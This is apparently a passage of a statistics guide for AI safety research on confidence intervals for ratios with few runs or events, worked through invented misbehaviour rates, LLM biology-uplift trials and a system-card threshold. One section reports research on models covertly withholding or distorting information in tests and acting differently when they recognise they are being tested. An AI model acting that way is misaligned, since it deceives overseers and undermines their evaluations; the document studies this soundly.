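We can see how much error the straight-line approximation introduces by holding the treated mean at 15% and moving the baseline mean to either end of its 95% interval (0.52% to 5.48%).

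| Baseline mean | Actual ratio | Delta method's straight line | Straight line on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52% | 29 | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| 3.00% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5.48% | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

If the true baseline is near 0.5%, the suspect data multiply misbehaviour by almost thirty, and neither linear approximation comes close to that ratio. The log-scale approximation is good when the baseline is above the measured 3% and poor when it is far below. This explains why the log interval's lower limit is close to Fieller's (2.0 against 2.3) but its upper limit is much lower (12.5 against 29.5).

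### Fieller's interval

E. C. Fieller worked on the problem in the 1930s and 1940s, partly in order to compare batches of insulin. The method avoids approximating the ratio's distribution by never dividing. It takes a candidate value $\rho$ for the true ratio and tests whether the data are compatible with it. If the true ratio is $\rho$, the treated mean minus $\rho$ times the baseline mean should be zero apart from noise. For independent groups the test statistic is

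$$T(\rho) = \frac{\bar y - \rho\,\bar x}{\sqrt{s_{\bar y}^2 + \rho^2 s_{\bar x}^2}}$$

and the interval consists of every $\rho$ for which $T(\rho)$ lies between $-t$ and $t$.

For a candidate ratio of 20, the test statistic's numerator is 15 − 20 × 3 = −45 and its denominator is the square root of 4.5 + 400 × 0.8, or 18.0. The statistic is therefore −2.50, which is within ±2.776, so the test does not reject a twentyfold effect. A candidate ratio of 2 gives 9 divided by 2.77, or 3.25, which is outside that range, so the test rejects it.

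There is no need to try candidates one at a time. Squaring the condition $|T(\rho)| \le t$ and collecting the powers of $\rho$ gives a quadratic:

$$(\bar x^2 - t^2 s_{\bar x}^2)\,\rho^2 - 2\,\bar x\,\bar y\,\rho + (\bar y^2 - t^2 s_{\bar y}^2) \le 0$$

For the invented data, $t^2$ is 7.709, so the quadratic is

$$2.833\,\rho^2 - 90\,\rho + 190.3 \le 0$$

Its roots are 2.28 and 29.5, and the inequality holds between them.

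The upper limit is far more sensitive to the multiplier than the lower limit. With eight degrees of freedom instead of four, the interval would be 2.6 to 16.4, and with a multiplier of 1.96 it would be 2.8 to 12.3. Most of the uncertainty about the upper limit comes from not knowing how close the baseline is to zero, and five runs provide little information about that.

If the runs are paired, the $\bar x\,\bar y$ in the quadratic becomes $\bar x\,\bar y - t^2\,\text{Cov}(\bar x,\bar y)$. If each baseline run had shared a seed with the treated run in the same position in the list, the interval would be narrower, from 3.7 to 18.3.

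Software may offer an older version of Fieller's interval that assumes both groups have the same variance and pools the two estimates. In the invented experiment, the variance is 22.5 for the treated runs and 4 for the baseline runs. Pooling would overstate the baseline variance so much that the interval would have no upper limit. Lee and Lin (2004), in *Generalized confidence intervals for the ratio of means of two normal populations*, compared blood carbon monoxide in 75 smokers and 121 nonsmokers, whose variances also differed. The pooled version gave an interval of 2.44 to 4.40 for the ratio, while their method, which does not pool, gave 2.57 to 3.95. In their simulations with 1,000 repetitions, the pooled version had good coverage when the variances were equal, but coverage worsened as the difference between them grew.

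Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, give a simple geometric picture of the quadratic. With the baseline mean on the horizontal axis and the treated mean on the vertical axis, the experiment is the point (3, 15), and the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin through that point. An ellipse around the point has the 95% intervals of the two means as its horizontal and vertical extents, here 0.52 to 5.48 and 9.1 to 20.9. The Fieller limits are the slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse.

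The steeper line has a slope of 29.5 because the left edge of the ellipse is only 0.52 from the vertical axis. A vertical line has an infinite slope, so the upper limit grows without bound as the ellipse approaches the axis.

Von Luxburg and Franz use this picture to prove that the interval has exactly 95% coverage for any number of pairs when the runs are normal and paired. A line with the true slope hits the ellipse exactly when an ordinary t-interval for a single mean contains zero, and that t-interval has exact coverage. For independent groups with unequal variances, coverage is only approximately 95%, but if the runs are normal, taking the degrees of freedom from the smaller group keeps it at 95% or above.

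### When Fieller's interval has no upper limit

If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, a baseline of zero is compatible with the data, and so is an arbitrarily large ratio. Algebraically, the coefficient of $\rho^2$ becomes negative and the inequality holds outside the two roots instead of between them. The interval therefore has two finite limits only if

$$\bar x^2 > t^2 s_{\bar x}^2$$

which is the condition for the baseline mean to differ significantly from zero. The standard error is the standard deviation of the runs divided by $\sqrt n$, so the condition is equivalent to

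$$\text{CV across baseline runs} < \frac{\sqrt n}{t}$$

| Baseline runs | Multiplier | Largest CV across runs that gives a bounded interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 3.182 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.776 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 2.262 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 2.093 | 2.14 |

Going from three runs to five doubles the tolerable CV, partly because $\sqrt n$ grows but mainly because the multiplier falls. The invented baseline has a CV of 0.67, which gives a bounded interval with five runs but not with three.

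Five runs are only just enough to give the ratio an upper limit. If the worst baseline run had misbehaved in 8% of answers instead of 6%, the CV would be 0.82, and the Fieller set would consist of every ratio above 1.85 and every ratio below about −221. Rates cannot be negative, so we could conclude only that the treated model misbehaves at least 1.85 times as often as the baseline model, with no upper limit. The inverse ratio would still be bounded, with the baseline model misbehaving at most 54% as often as the treated model, because the treated mean is seven standard errors above zero.

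When the ellipse contains the origin, both means are compatible with zero and the set includes every number. Statisticians call the set with a gap "exclusive unbounded" and the set without one "completely unbounded".

Franz works through an example from a study of retinal cells, with three measurements per condition. The denominators are 6.34, 4.02 and 2.88. Their CV is 0.400, and above 0.403 Fieller's interval would have no upper limit. The estimated ratio is 1.88, with an interval of −0.03 to 3.79 if the denominator is treated as exact, −1.88 to 5.64 by the delta method, and −0.02 to 498.75 by Fieller's. Fieller's upper limit of 498.75 is no more informative than infinity, but the delta method's 5.64 misleadingly suggests that three measurements per condition ruled out a ratio of 10.

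### The Gleser–Hwang theorem

Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that for a class of problems that includes ratios, no method can have both a guaranteed positive level of confidence and a finite expected length. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, restate this as a minimum coverage of zero for intervals with finite length at any fixed sample size, however large. An infinite interval is therefore not necessarily a failure of the method, and a researcher who switches to a method that always gives finite limits loses the guaranteed level of confidence.

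Suppose a method always gives a finite upper limit and the true baseline mean is exactly zero. Then the upper limit is below some number $B$ in 99.9% of repetitions of the experiment. A true baseline mean slightly above zero can make the true ratio larger than $B$ while leaving the distribution of the data almost unchanged. The interval still ends below $B$ in about 99.9% of repetitions, so it misses the true ratio in all of those.

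The theorem applies to the delta method, the log interval and the interval that treats the baseline as exact, because all three give finite limits whenever the measured baseline isn't zero. It concerns their worst case, and the delta method works well when the true baseline is ten standard errors above zero. But a researcher with a few runs doesn't know this distance.

The theorem does not apply to Fieller's interval, because that interval can be infinite. According to Lee and Lin, Koschat proved in 1987 that when the two variances are equal, Fieller's solution is the only procedure in a large class of sensible ones that has exact coverage for all true values.

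*Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (2026) recounts that Ericsson and colleagues, working with Norwegian data, obtained a 95% interval that ran from zero to infinity. Such an interval is certain to contain the true ratio, but its confidence level is 95% rather than 100% because the level describes how often the method succeeds over many repetitions. The infinite intervals count among the successes, so the finite ones must miss more than 5% of the time for the total to come out at 95%. If a tenth of the intervals are infinite, the finite ones have a coverage of 94.4%.

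The gap can be far larger. Franz points out that the coverage of the finite intervals alone can be arbitrarily low, because reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite is a method that never gives an infinite interval. A laboratory that drops a comparison whenever Fieller's interval is infinite therefore loses the coverage guarantee on the comparisons it keeps. Franz mentions one remedy, from Tsao and Hwang, of stating the confidence as 100% when the set is completely unbounded and as 95% otherwise, including for sets with a gap.

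The theorem also assumes that the true baseline could be arbitrarily close to zero. Researchers may have good reason to think otherwise, for example if every model of a certain kind misbehaves at least occasionally. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019), in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, show that this knowledge helps, but only up to a point. Given a positive lower bound on the baseline mean and upper bounds on the variability, they construct finite intervals that are valid for every distribution within those bounds, at confidence levels up to

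$$1 - \frac{2\,\text{CV}^2}{n}$$

where the CV is the largest that the bounds allow for a single baseline observation. They suggest estimating this quantity from the data as a rough check on the delta method. For the invented baseline it is 82%, so by this check a 95% delta interval is not trustworthy. Reaching 95% with the same CV would take 18 runs per group. The factor of 2 can be reduced towards 1 if one accepts an ever longer interval, but even then the limit for five runs would stay below 91.2%. The check is deliberately pessimistic, since it allows for every distribution with a given mean and variance and not only for well-behaved ones.

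A confidence interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to be useful. *Measured or Real* (2026) applies a Fieller-type interval to correlations corrected for unreliable measurements. In 4,000 simulated runs, nominal 90% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. But when the reliability was only 0.2, the average interval was about 1.9 wide on a scale from −1 to 1, so it excluded almost no possible values. At that reliability, the data do not contain enough information to justify a finite interval.

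### Resampling a handful of runs

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Given five baseline runs, it draws five at random with replacement, does the same with the treated runs, and calculates the ratio. It repeats this a few thousand times. The percentile bootstrap takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios as the interval. The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap shifts those percentiles according to how many resampled ratios fall below the original one and how strongly the standard error appears to change with the size of the ratio.

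Researchers like the bootstrap because it needs no formula and does not assume that the data are normal, but it relies on the sample resembling the population, which is hard to justify with three runs. Three runs have only ten distinct resamples: one with each run once, six with one run twice and another once, and three with a single run three times. Drawing 10,000 resamples repeats these ten without adding information.

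A nominal 95% percentile bootstrap interval for the mean of three runs extends from the smallest run to the largest. A resample draws the smallest run all three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% cut off in the lower tail, and the same holds for the largest run in the upper tail. If the runs come from a symmetric distribution, all three fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval has 75% coverage even before any ratio is computed.

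Five runs have 126 distinct resamples, which is better but still coarse. Resampled means also vary too little, because the bootstrap in effect divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$ when it estimates the variance. This makes the standard error 18% too small with three runs and 11% too small with five. In the invented experiment, the largest possible resampled ratio is 21, from drawing the 1% baseline run and the 21% treated run five times each, so no resample can reach Fieller's upper limit of 29.5.

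The percentile and BCa intervals are always finite if no baseline run is zero, so the Gleser–Hwang theorem applies to them too. Hwang (1995), in *Fieller's Problems and Resampling Techniques*, found that such intervals have low coverage and proposed resampling Fieller's statistic $T$ instead of the ratio. Each resample gives a value of $T$, computed with the measured ratio in place of $\rho$, and the spread of these values replaces the t-distribution multiplier. The quadratic then gives the limits as before, including infinite ones where necessary. For non-normal data, the coverage error of Hwang's method shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for Fieller's.

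Von Luxburg and Franz found that when Hwang's method uses different multipliers for the two sides to account for skewed data, it can return a set that is infinite in one direction only, even though a baseline compatible with zero should allow large ratios of either sign. This happened about 20 times in 1,000 repetitions. They recommend using the method only with a single symmetric multiplier. Very small samples can also leave $T$ undefined if the standard error is recalculated in each resample. With three pairs, one resample in nine consists of the same pair three times, so its standard error is zero.

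Von Luxburg and Franz also justify a rough but obvious method, which starts with a confidence interval for each mean. The lower limit for the ratio is the numerator's lower limit divided by the denominator's upper limit, and the upper limit is the numerator's upper limit divided by the denominator's lower limit. If both intervals have 95% confidence, each misses its true mean at most 5% of the time, so the interval for the ratio has at least 90% confidence. For the invented data, it runs from 9.1/5.48 to 20.9/0.52, or 1.7 to 40. To guarantee 95% confidence, each mean would need a 97.5% interval. The baseline's interval would then include zero, and the ratio would have no upper limit.

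### Simulation tests with twenty or more observations

Simulations can measure coverage because the true ratio is known. Franz drew samples of 20 and 500 pairs from normal distributions with a wide range of CVs and calculated 95% intervals. Fieller's method had close to 95% coverage across the whole range, and Hwang's bootstrap did equally well. The delta method and the BCa bootstrap were accurate when the denominator's mean was typically significantly different from zero, and failed otherwise. As a rule of thumb, Franz accepts them if the CV of the denominator's mean is below 1/3. Treating the denominator as exact failed whenever the denominator had a larger CV than the numerator, even if both CVs were small. The invented experiment is such a case, with a CV of 0.67 for the denominator and 0.32 for the numerator.

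Franz also tested intervals around the mean of ratios, which became less accurate with more data. With 20 pairs they were accurate for denominator CVs below 1, but with 500 pairs the CV had to be below 0.03. Because the mean of ratios is biased, a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value until it excludes the correct one.

The tests by Deng and colleagues are the most favourable to the delta method. They used samples of 20, 50, 200 and 2,000 per group, with 10,000 simulated data sets for each setting. The coverage of nominal 95% intervals at the smallest sample size was as follows:

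| Data | Fieller | Delta method |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, means 1 and 1.1, standard deviation 0.1 | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Counts (Poisson), means 1 and 1.1 | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| Yes-or-no outcomes, rates 50% and 60% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

With 200 or more observations, the two methods were practically indistinguishable, and Deng and colleagues recommend the delta method with a bias correction because it is simple. That is reasonable for online experiments with thousands of users. But in these tests the CV of the baseline mean never exceeded about 0.22, compared with 0.298 in the invented experiment, and every sample had at least 20 observations.

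Derumigny and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, giving the denominator a standard deviation of 1 and a mean between 0.01 and 0.75, and drawing 5,000 samples for each setting. With a mean of 0.01, the delta method's coverage came close to 95% only above 300,000 observations. It takes that many observations to bring the CV of the denominator's sample mean down to 0.18, roughly the CV that Deng and colleagues had with 20 observations. When Derumigny and colleagues let the mean shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, which keeps the CV of the sample mean constant, coverage stayed far below 95% at every sample size. The percentile bootstrap had better coverage than the delta method in several of their settings, with samples of up to a few thousand.

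Von Luxburg and Franz tested non-normal data, using samples of 20, 100 and 1,000 observations, a nominal coverage of 90% and 1,000 repetitions. When one of the two variables followed the strongly skewed exponential distribution, Fieller's interval was still slightly conservative and Hwang's bootstrap interval slightly too narrow, even with 20 observations. With distributions so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite, the coverage of both fell below 20%. Coverage never fell below 70% for a version of the division method above that uses special bootstrap intervals for each mean.

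### What is known about three to five runs

The evidence for very small samples is weaker. Franz warns that with fewer than 15 pairs, all the bootstrap methods, including Hwang's, have slightly less coverage than intended, but does not show the simulations.

The most relevant tests are those of Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, who simulated each setting 100,000 times with groups as small as four. Their own method refines Fieller's by recalculating the degrees of freedom for each candidate ratio, using the same approach that Welch's t-test applies to the difference between two means. For a large candidate ratio, nearly all the noise comes from the baseline, so the degrees of freedom fall towards those of the baseline group. They also offer a shortcut that calculates the degrees of freedom once, at the measured ratio.

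With five runs per group and equal true means, the Welch-type interval had 94.7% to 95.6% coverage, and the log interval had 94.9% to 96.3%. The log interval missed up to about twice as often on one side as on the other. With four runs per group, one-sided Welch-type tests at the 5% level gave false alarms 4.3% to 5.2% of the time. So under the conditions of these tests, good intervals exist for four or five runs per group.

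Those conditions are narrow. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues considered only normal data with means at least three standard deviations above zero, because they reasoned that a positive quantity with a lower mean cannot be close to normal. This limits the CV across runs to 1/3. The invented baseline's CV is twice that, and a normal distribution with its mean and standard deviation would put one run in fifteen below zero. The Welch-type interval had an average width of 1.43 even at the edge of the tested range, with five runs per group, a CV of 1/3 in both groups and a true ratio of 1.

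Outside that range, the two methods can give different intervals, although their coverage in the simulations was almost identical. For the invented data, the full Welch-type method gives an interval of 2.6 to 28.8, and the shortcut gives 2.5 to 19.5. The shortcut uses 5.7 degrees of freedom, calculated at the measured ratio of 5. Near a ratio of 29 the appropriate number is close to 4, so the shortcut's multiplier is too small for the upper limit.

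None of these simulations used three runs per group, and none combined five runs with a baseline CV above 1/3 or with skewed data. Theory covers some of the untested cases. With three to five normally distributed runs, Fieller's interval is exact for paired runs, and it is conservative for independent groups if the degrees of freedom come from the smaller group. Neither guarantee extends to skewed rates, and three runs are too few to tell whether rates are skewed.

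Rare bad runs are probably the worst case. Suppose that 19 baseline runs in 20 misbehave in about 1% of answers and the other misbehaves in 40%. The true average is about 3%. A sample of five runs will include no bad run 77% of the time, and the researchers will see five rates close to 1% with hardly any spread. Their ratio will be about three times too large, and every method described here will give a narrow interval based on the wrong baseline.

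## Ratios of rates: evaluations and human trials with few events

Many ratios in safety research compare how often an event occurred, such as a participant completing a task or a model misbehaving in an answer. The precision of these ratios depends mostly on the number of events, which may be very small even in a study with many participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, 77 could use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The primary endpoint was completing three core laboratory tasks. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, so the trial's main result is based on nine completions.

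### Risk ratios and odds ratios

The risk ratio is the success rate in the LLM group divided by the rate in the internet group, which is (4/77)/(5/76), or 0.79. The odds ratio uses odds instead of rates. Odds are events divided by non-events, here successes divided by failures, so the odds ratio is (4/73)/(5/71), or 0.78. The two ratios are close because almost everyone failed, which makes the number of failures in each group nearly equal to the number of participants.

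Risk ratios and odds ratios diverge when events are common. On one of the trial's tasks, 53 of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without, which gives a risk ratio of 1.25 and an odds ratio of 1.79. Anyone who reads the odds ratio as "79% more likely to succeed" overstates the 25% gain threefold.

Researchers still have reasons to use odds ratios. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them directly. Switching from counting successes to counting failures also turns an odds ratio into its reciprocal, which is not true of a risk ratio. On the same task, the odds ratio is 1.79 for success and 1/1.79 for failure, but the risk ratio is 1.25 for success and 0.70 for failure, not 1/1.25, or 0.80. Finally, a risk ratio, unlike an odds ratio, cannot exceed one divided by the baseline rate. With 55% of the baseline group succeeding, no treatment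 could produce a risk ratio above 1.81.

If $p_0$ is the baseline rate, the conversion is

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{odds ratio}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 \times \text{odds ratio}}$$

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet. But the interval it gives, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, and its adjusted accuracies of about 5% and just over 17% have a ratio closer to 3.5. Converting the odds ratio to a ratio of accuracies, with a baseline of 5%, gives 3.6, with an interval of 2.4 to 5.3. That interval is a little too narrow because the conversion treats the 5% as exact. The effect is still large, but "four times as accurate" overstates it. The effect also varied a great deal. The ratio of average scores was 5.4 on one benchmark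 and 0.9 on another, and it was undefined on one task because both groups scored zero.

### The interval around nine successes

For a rate of $x$ events among $n$ independent people, the squared CV is approximately $1/x - 1/n$. The variance of a log ratio is the sum of the two squared CVs, so for $x_1$ events among $n_1$ people and $x_0$ among $n_0$,

$$\text{Var}(\ln \text{RR}) \approx \frac{1}{x_1} - \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{x_0} - \frac{1}{n_0}$$

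For the trial, the variance of the log ratio is 1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76 = 0.424, so the standard error is 0.651. Multiplying by 1.96 and exponentiating gives a factor of 3.58, so the 95% interval runs from 0.79/3.58 to 0.79 × 3.58, or 0.22 to 2.83. For the log odds ratio, the variance is the sum of the reciprocals of all four counts (4, 73, 5 and 71), which gives an interval of 0.20 to 3.02 for the odds ratio.

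When events are rare, the $1/n$ terms have little effect on the CV. Five successes among 76 people give the baseline rate a CV of 0.43, and five among 76,000 would give 0.45. Both are higher than the 0.298 from the five training runs in the invented experiment. To narrow the interval to a factor of two either way, each group needs about 16 events, and a factor of 1.5 requires about 47. In the actual trial, two more successes in the LLM group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

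The log interval is less reliable with small counts, because a count that is low by chance distorts the standard error as well as the rate. A score interval avoids this by testing candidate ratios one at a time, much as Fieller's interval does for means. For each candidate, it finds the best-fitting pair of true rates with that ratio and calculates the standard error from those rates. It keeps the candidate if chance could plausibly explain the difference between the observed counts and the counts those rates predict. Hong and colleagues used Koopman's version and got an interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

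Before they knew who was in which group, they also replaced their preregistered z-test with Fisher's exact test. The z-test assumes that the difference in rates is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption with so few successes. Fisher's test takes the nine successes as given, and it puts the probability that at least four would fall in the LLM group at 76% if LLMs made no difference.

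LLMs may still have affected the endpoint. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15, which is well inside the interval. At the baseline rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

The difference between the rates is much more informative. It was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9, which rules out both the planned difference of 21.6 points and the 15 points that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted (12% against 27%). A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, reports that the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That seems a reasonable response to the low success rates and the small difference, but the ratio does not support it, since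 the predicted ratio of 2.25 is as compatible with the data as the planned one.

The ratio does help in comparing the laboratory trial (0.79) with Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks (3.6). Taken at face value, the log ratios differ by about 2.2 standard errors, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Hong and colleagues suggest that written questions leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard, and that novices may struggle to get good help from LLMs.

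### What pooling and a prior contribute

The same trial also produced a ratio of 1.42, which seems to contradict the 0.79 but comes from a Bayesian model that Hong and colleagues later fitted to all five of the trial's tasks.

| Estimate | Ratio | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Completing all three core tasks |
| Model, core tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | Completing all three core tasks |
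| Model, new task | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | A hypothetical further task of the same type |

The intervals in the last two rows are credible intervals, so each ratio has a 95% probability of being inside its interval, given the model and its assumptions. Two of the upper limits are 2.62 by coincidence. Under the model, the probability that LLMs help on a typical task is 85.5%.

Most of the extra information comes from pooling the five tasks, which together have about 280 successes, compared with nine for the endpoint. The tasks' separate risk ratios were 1.05, 1.25, 0.85, 1.54 and 1.58, none of them significantly different from 1. Partial pooling assumes that these ratios vary around a common average and estimates the average and the spread together. It then moves each task's ratio towards the average, most strongly for tasks with few successes. The LLM group did better on two of the three core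 tasks, and the pooled model uses those successes even when the same person failed another task and so missed the endpoint.

The model also has to account for each participant's skill, because a person who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at the next. Versions with a skill term for each participant predicted held-out results far better than versions without one, so 280 successes provide less information than 280 independent successes would.

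A prior assigns probabilities to possible values before the data come in. Hong and colleagues describe theirs as weakly informative, meant only to keep the estimates in a reasonable range. A simpler calculation on the endpoint alone shows the effect of such a prior. Suppose the log ratio has a normal prior centred on no effect with standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of the probability on ratios between about one seventh and seven. Combining it with the nine successes moves the estimate from 0.79 to 0.85 and narrows the log interval from 0.22–2.83 to 0.29–2.47. A prior centred on no effect can pull a ratio towards 1 but not past it, so the shift from below 1 to 1.42 must come from the other tasks.

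The prior probably matters more for the width of the last interval, because a prediction for a new task depends on how much the effect varies between tasks, and five tasks are too few to estimate that well. The 1.42 is also a post-hoc estimate for a different outcome. It is the better guide to whether LLMs helped somewhat with individual tasks, but the 0.79 is still the answer to the question the trial was designed to test.

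### A threshold and an undefined error bar

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes safety tests of the model, used uplift ratios from a much smaller trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people wrote a plan with or without a model's help, and experts graded the plans as percentages. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. The reported uplifts were 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. These are ratios of average scores, not risk ratios, because the trial didn't count events.

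The account of the trial does not define the "±", and the uncertainty in the ratio depends heavily on what it means. With nine people per group, the log-scale intervals would be:

| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4 (2.53) | Sonnet 4 (1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across participants | 1.6 to 3.9 | 1.1 to 2.7 |
| 95% margin of error of the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.7 to 9.2 | 0.4 to 6.5 |

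Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. It concluded that Opus 4 was too close to the threshold to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. That conclusion holds however the "±" is read, because all three intervals for Opus 4 include 2.8. On this trial alone, the conclusion that Sonnet 4 fell short of the threshold holds only if the "±" is a standard deviation, but Anthropic also relied on other tests.

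Both ratios divide by the same control average, so chance variation among those 8 to 10 people shifts both ratios in the same direction. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.86, above the lower threshold. Neither model could have reached the upper threshold, because scores cannot exceed 100% and the largest possible uplift over a control average of 25% is therefore 4.

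When nearly everyone in the baseline group succeeds, the ratio of success rates cannot rise much above 1, however much the model helps. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an earlier laboratory pilot with eight people that found no evidence of uplift, but the participants without a model also did surprisingly well. Anthropic treats the pilot as weak evidence either way.

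### A thirtyfold reduction

A reduction factor is the rate before a treatment divided by the rate after it. The better the treatment works, the closer the denominator gets to zero and the less stable the factor becomes.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting (*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). They then measured covert actions, meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to a task, in more than 180 test environments. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI summarises these ratios, 32.5 and 29, as about thirtyfold.

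Because of rounding alone, the first ratio could be anywhere from 28 to 39, since a reported 0.4% could be anything from 0.35% to 0.45%, and 13% anything from 12.5% to 13.5%. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty, but the announcement gives percentages without counts, so the amount depends on how many tests we assume. If each rate came from 1,000 independent tests, o3 acted covertly 130 times before the training and 4 times after it. One fewer covert action after the training would have raised the ratio from 32.5 to 43, and one more would have lowered it to 26. The log interval is 12 to 88, and nearly all of its width comes from the small count of 4. With 10,000 tests per rate, the interval would be 24 to 44.

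The percentage removed is more stable than the ratio. A factor of 12 means that the training removed 92% of covert actions, and a factor of 88 means that it removed 99%. Both are large improvements, and a reader who sees the percentages is less likely to think that a method with a factor of 60 is twice as good as one with a factor of 30.

The main doubt about the result is what the tests measured, which none of these intervals covers. The trained models more often recognised that they were being tested, and OpenAI found that such awareness itself reduces covert actions. On a separate test built to resemble ordinary conversations, the same kind of training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%, a factor of 2.2. OpenAI warns against comparing the two results directly, because the methods differ. Even so, the evidence supports a large reduction in the original test environments much better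 than a thirtyfold reduction in ordinary use.

### Zero counts

If the trained model had acted covertly in none of the 1,000 tests, the reduction factor would be infinite, and the formula for its variance would contain 1/0. But a model with a true rate of 0.3% would also produce no events in 1,000 tests 5% of the time. In general, after zero events in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$.

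The traditional remedy is a continuity correction, which adds 0.5 to every count of events and non-events. The factor becomes 130.5/0.5, or 261. But adding 1 gives 131 and adding 0.1 gives 1,301, so the estimate depends mainly on the constant the researcher chose.

A score interval needs no correction, since it never divides by the observed rate. A Bayesian interval does not need one either, because it starts from a prior for each rate. Two common priors are the uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. For a fall from 130 events to none, in 1,000 tests each, the methods give:

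| Method | 95% interval for the reduction factor |
|---|---|
| Log interval after adding a half | 16 to 4,200 |
| Score interval | 34 to infinity |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 35 to 5,200 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 52 to 265,000 |

The lower limits are of the same order because the data show that the rate after training is low. The data barely constrain the upper limits, since it would take hundreds of thousands of clean tests to distinguish a rate of 0.001% from one of 0.0001%. A zero count can therefore support at most a lower limit ("at least 34 times").

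Leaving out comparisons with a zero count is worse than any of these methods. If a laboratory tests twenty interventions and reports a reduction factor only where some bad behaviour remains, it discards the interventions that may have worked best.

### Many prompts, few runs

Every formula so far in this section assumes independent outcomes, but answers from the same training run are not independent evidence about a training method. The intraclass correlation measures their dependence. It is the correlation between two answers from the same run, or equivalently the share of the total variance that lies between runs. If $k$ runs each answer $m$ prompts and the intraclass correlation is $r$, the variance of the overall rate is larger than for independent answers by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\,r$, known as the design effect. The answers are therefore worth

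$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. For three runs with 1,000 prompts each and an intraclass correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.02 = 20.98, and the 3,000 answers are worth 143.

| Runs | Prompts per run | Total answers | Effective number at $r = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 101 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 143 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 149 |
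| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 430 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 1,007 |

Three runs are equivalent to at most 3/0.02 = 150 independent answers, however many prompts the researchers add. Spreading the same 3,000 prompts over ten runs triples the effective number of independent answers, but training seven more models usually costs far more than adding prompts.

For a behaviour with an average rate of 3%, even a correlation as small as 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation between runs of 2.4 percentage points. The baseline runs in the invented experiment vary slightly less than that. If each of its ten models answered 1,000 prompts, the totals would be 150 bad answers in 5,000 against 750 in 5,000, a ratio of 5. Treating all 10,000 answers as independent would give an interval of 4.2 to 5.9 around that ratio. Using one rate per run gives a log interval of 2.0 to 12.5.

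Even 143 overstates the precision of a study with three runs, because the formula assumes a known intraclass correlation and three runs give only a very rough estimate of it. If the runs' rates are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the variance between runs extends from about a quarter of the estimate to nearly 40 times it. It is safer to calculate one rate for each run and analyse the three rates, using the t-distribution's multiplier of 4.303 instead of 1.96.

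Results also cluster by person and by test environment. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten participants did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, several hundred attempts in total, and alternated between working with and without LLMs. Another 47 people did the coding tasks, typically one each. Alternating is a good design because each person's general ability affects both conditions and largely cancels. But people also differ in how much they gain from an LLM, and the sample for measuring that gain on the written and multiple-choice tasks is ten people, not several hundred attempts. The covert-action tests have the same structure. If all four of the remaining events in the 1,000-test example came from one environment, they would be closer to one independent event than to four.

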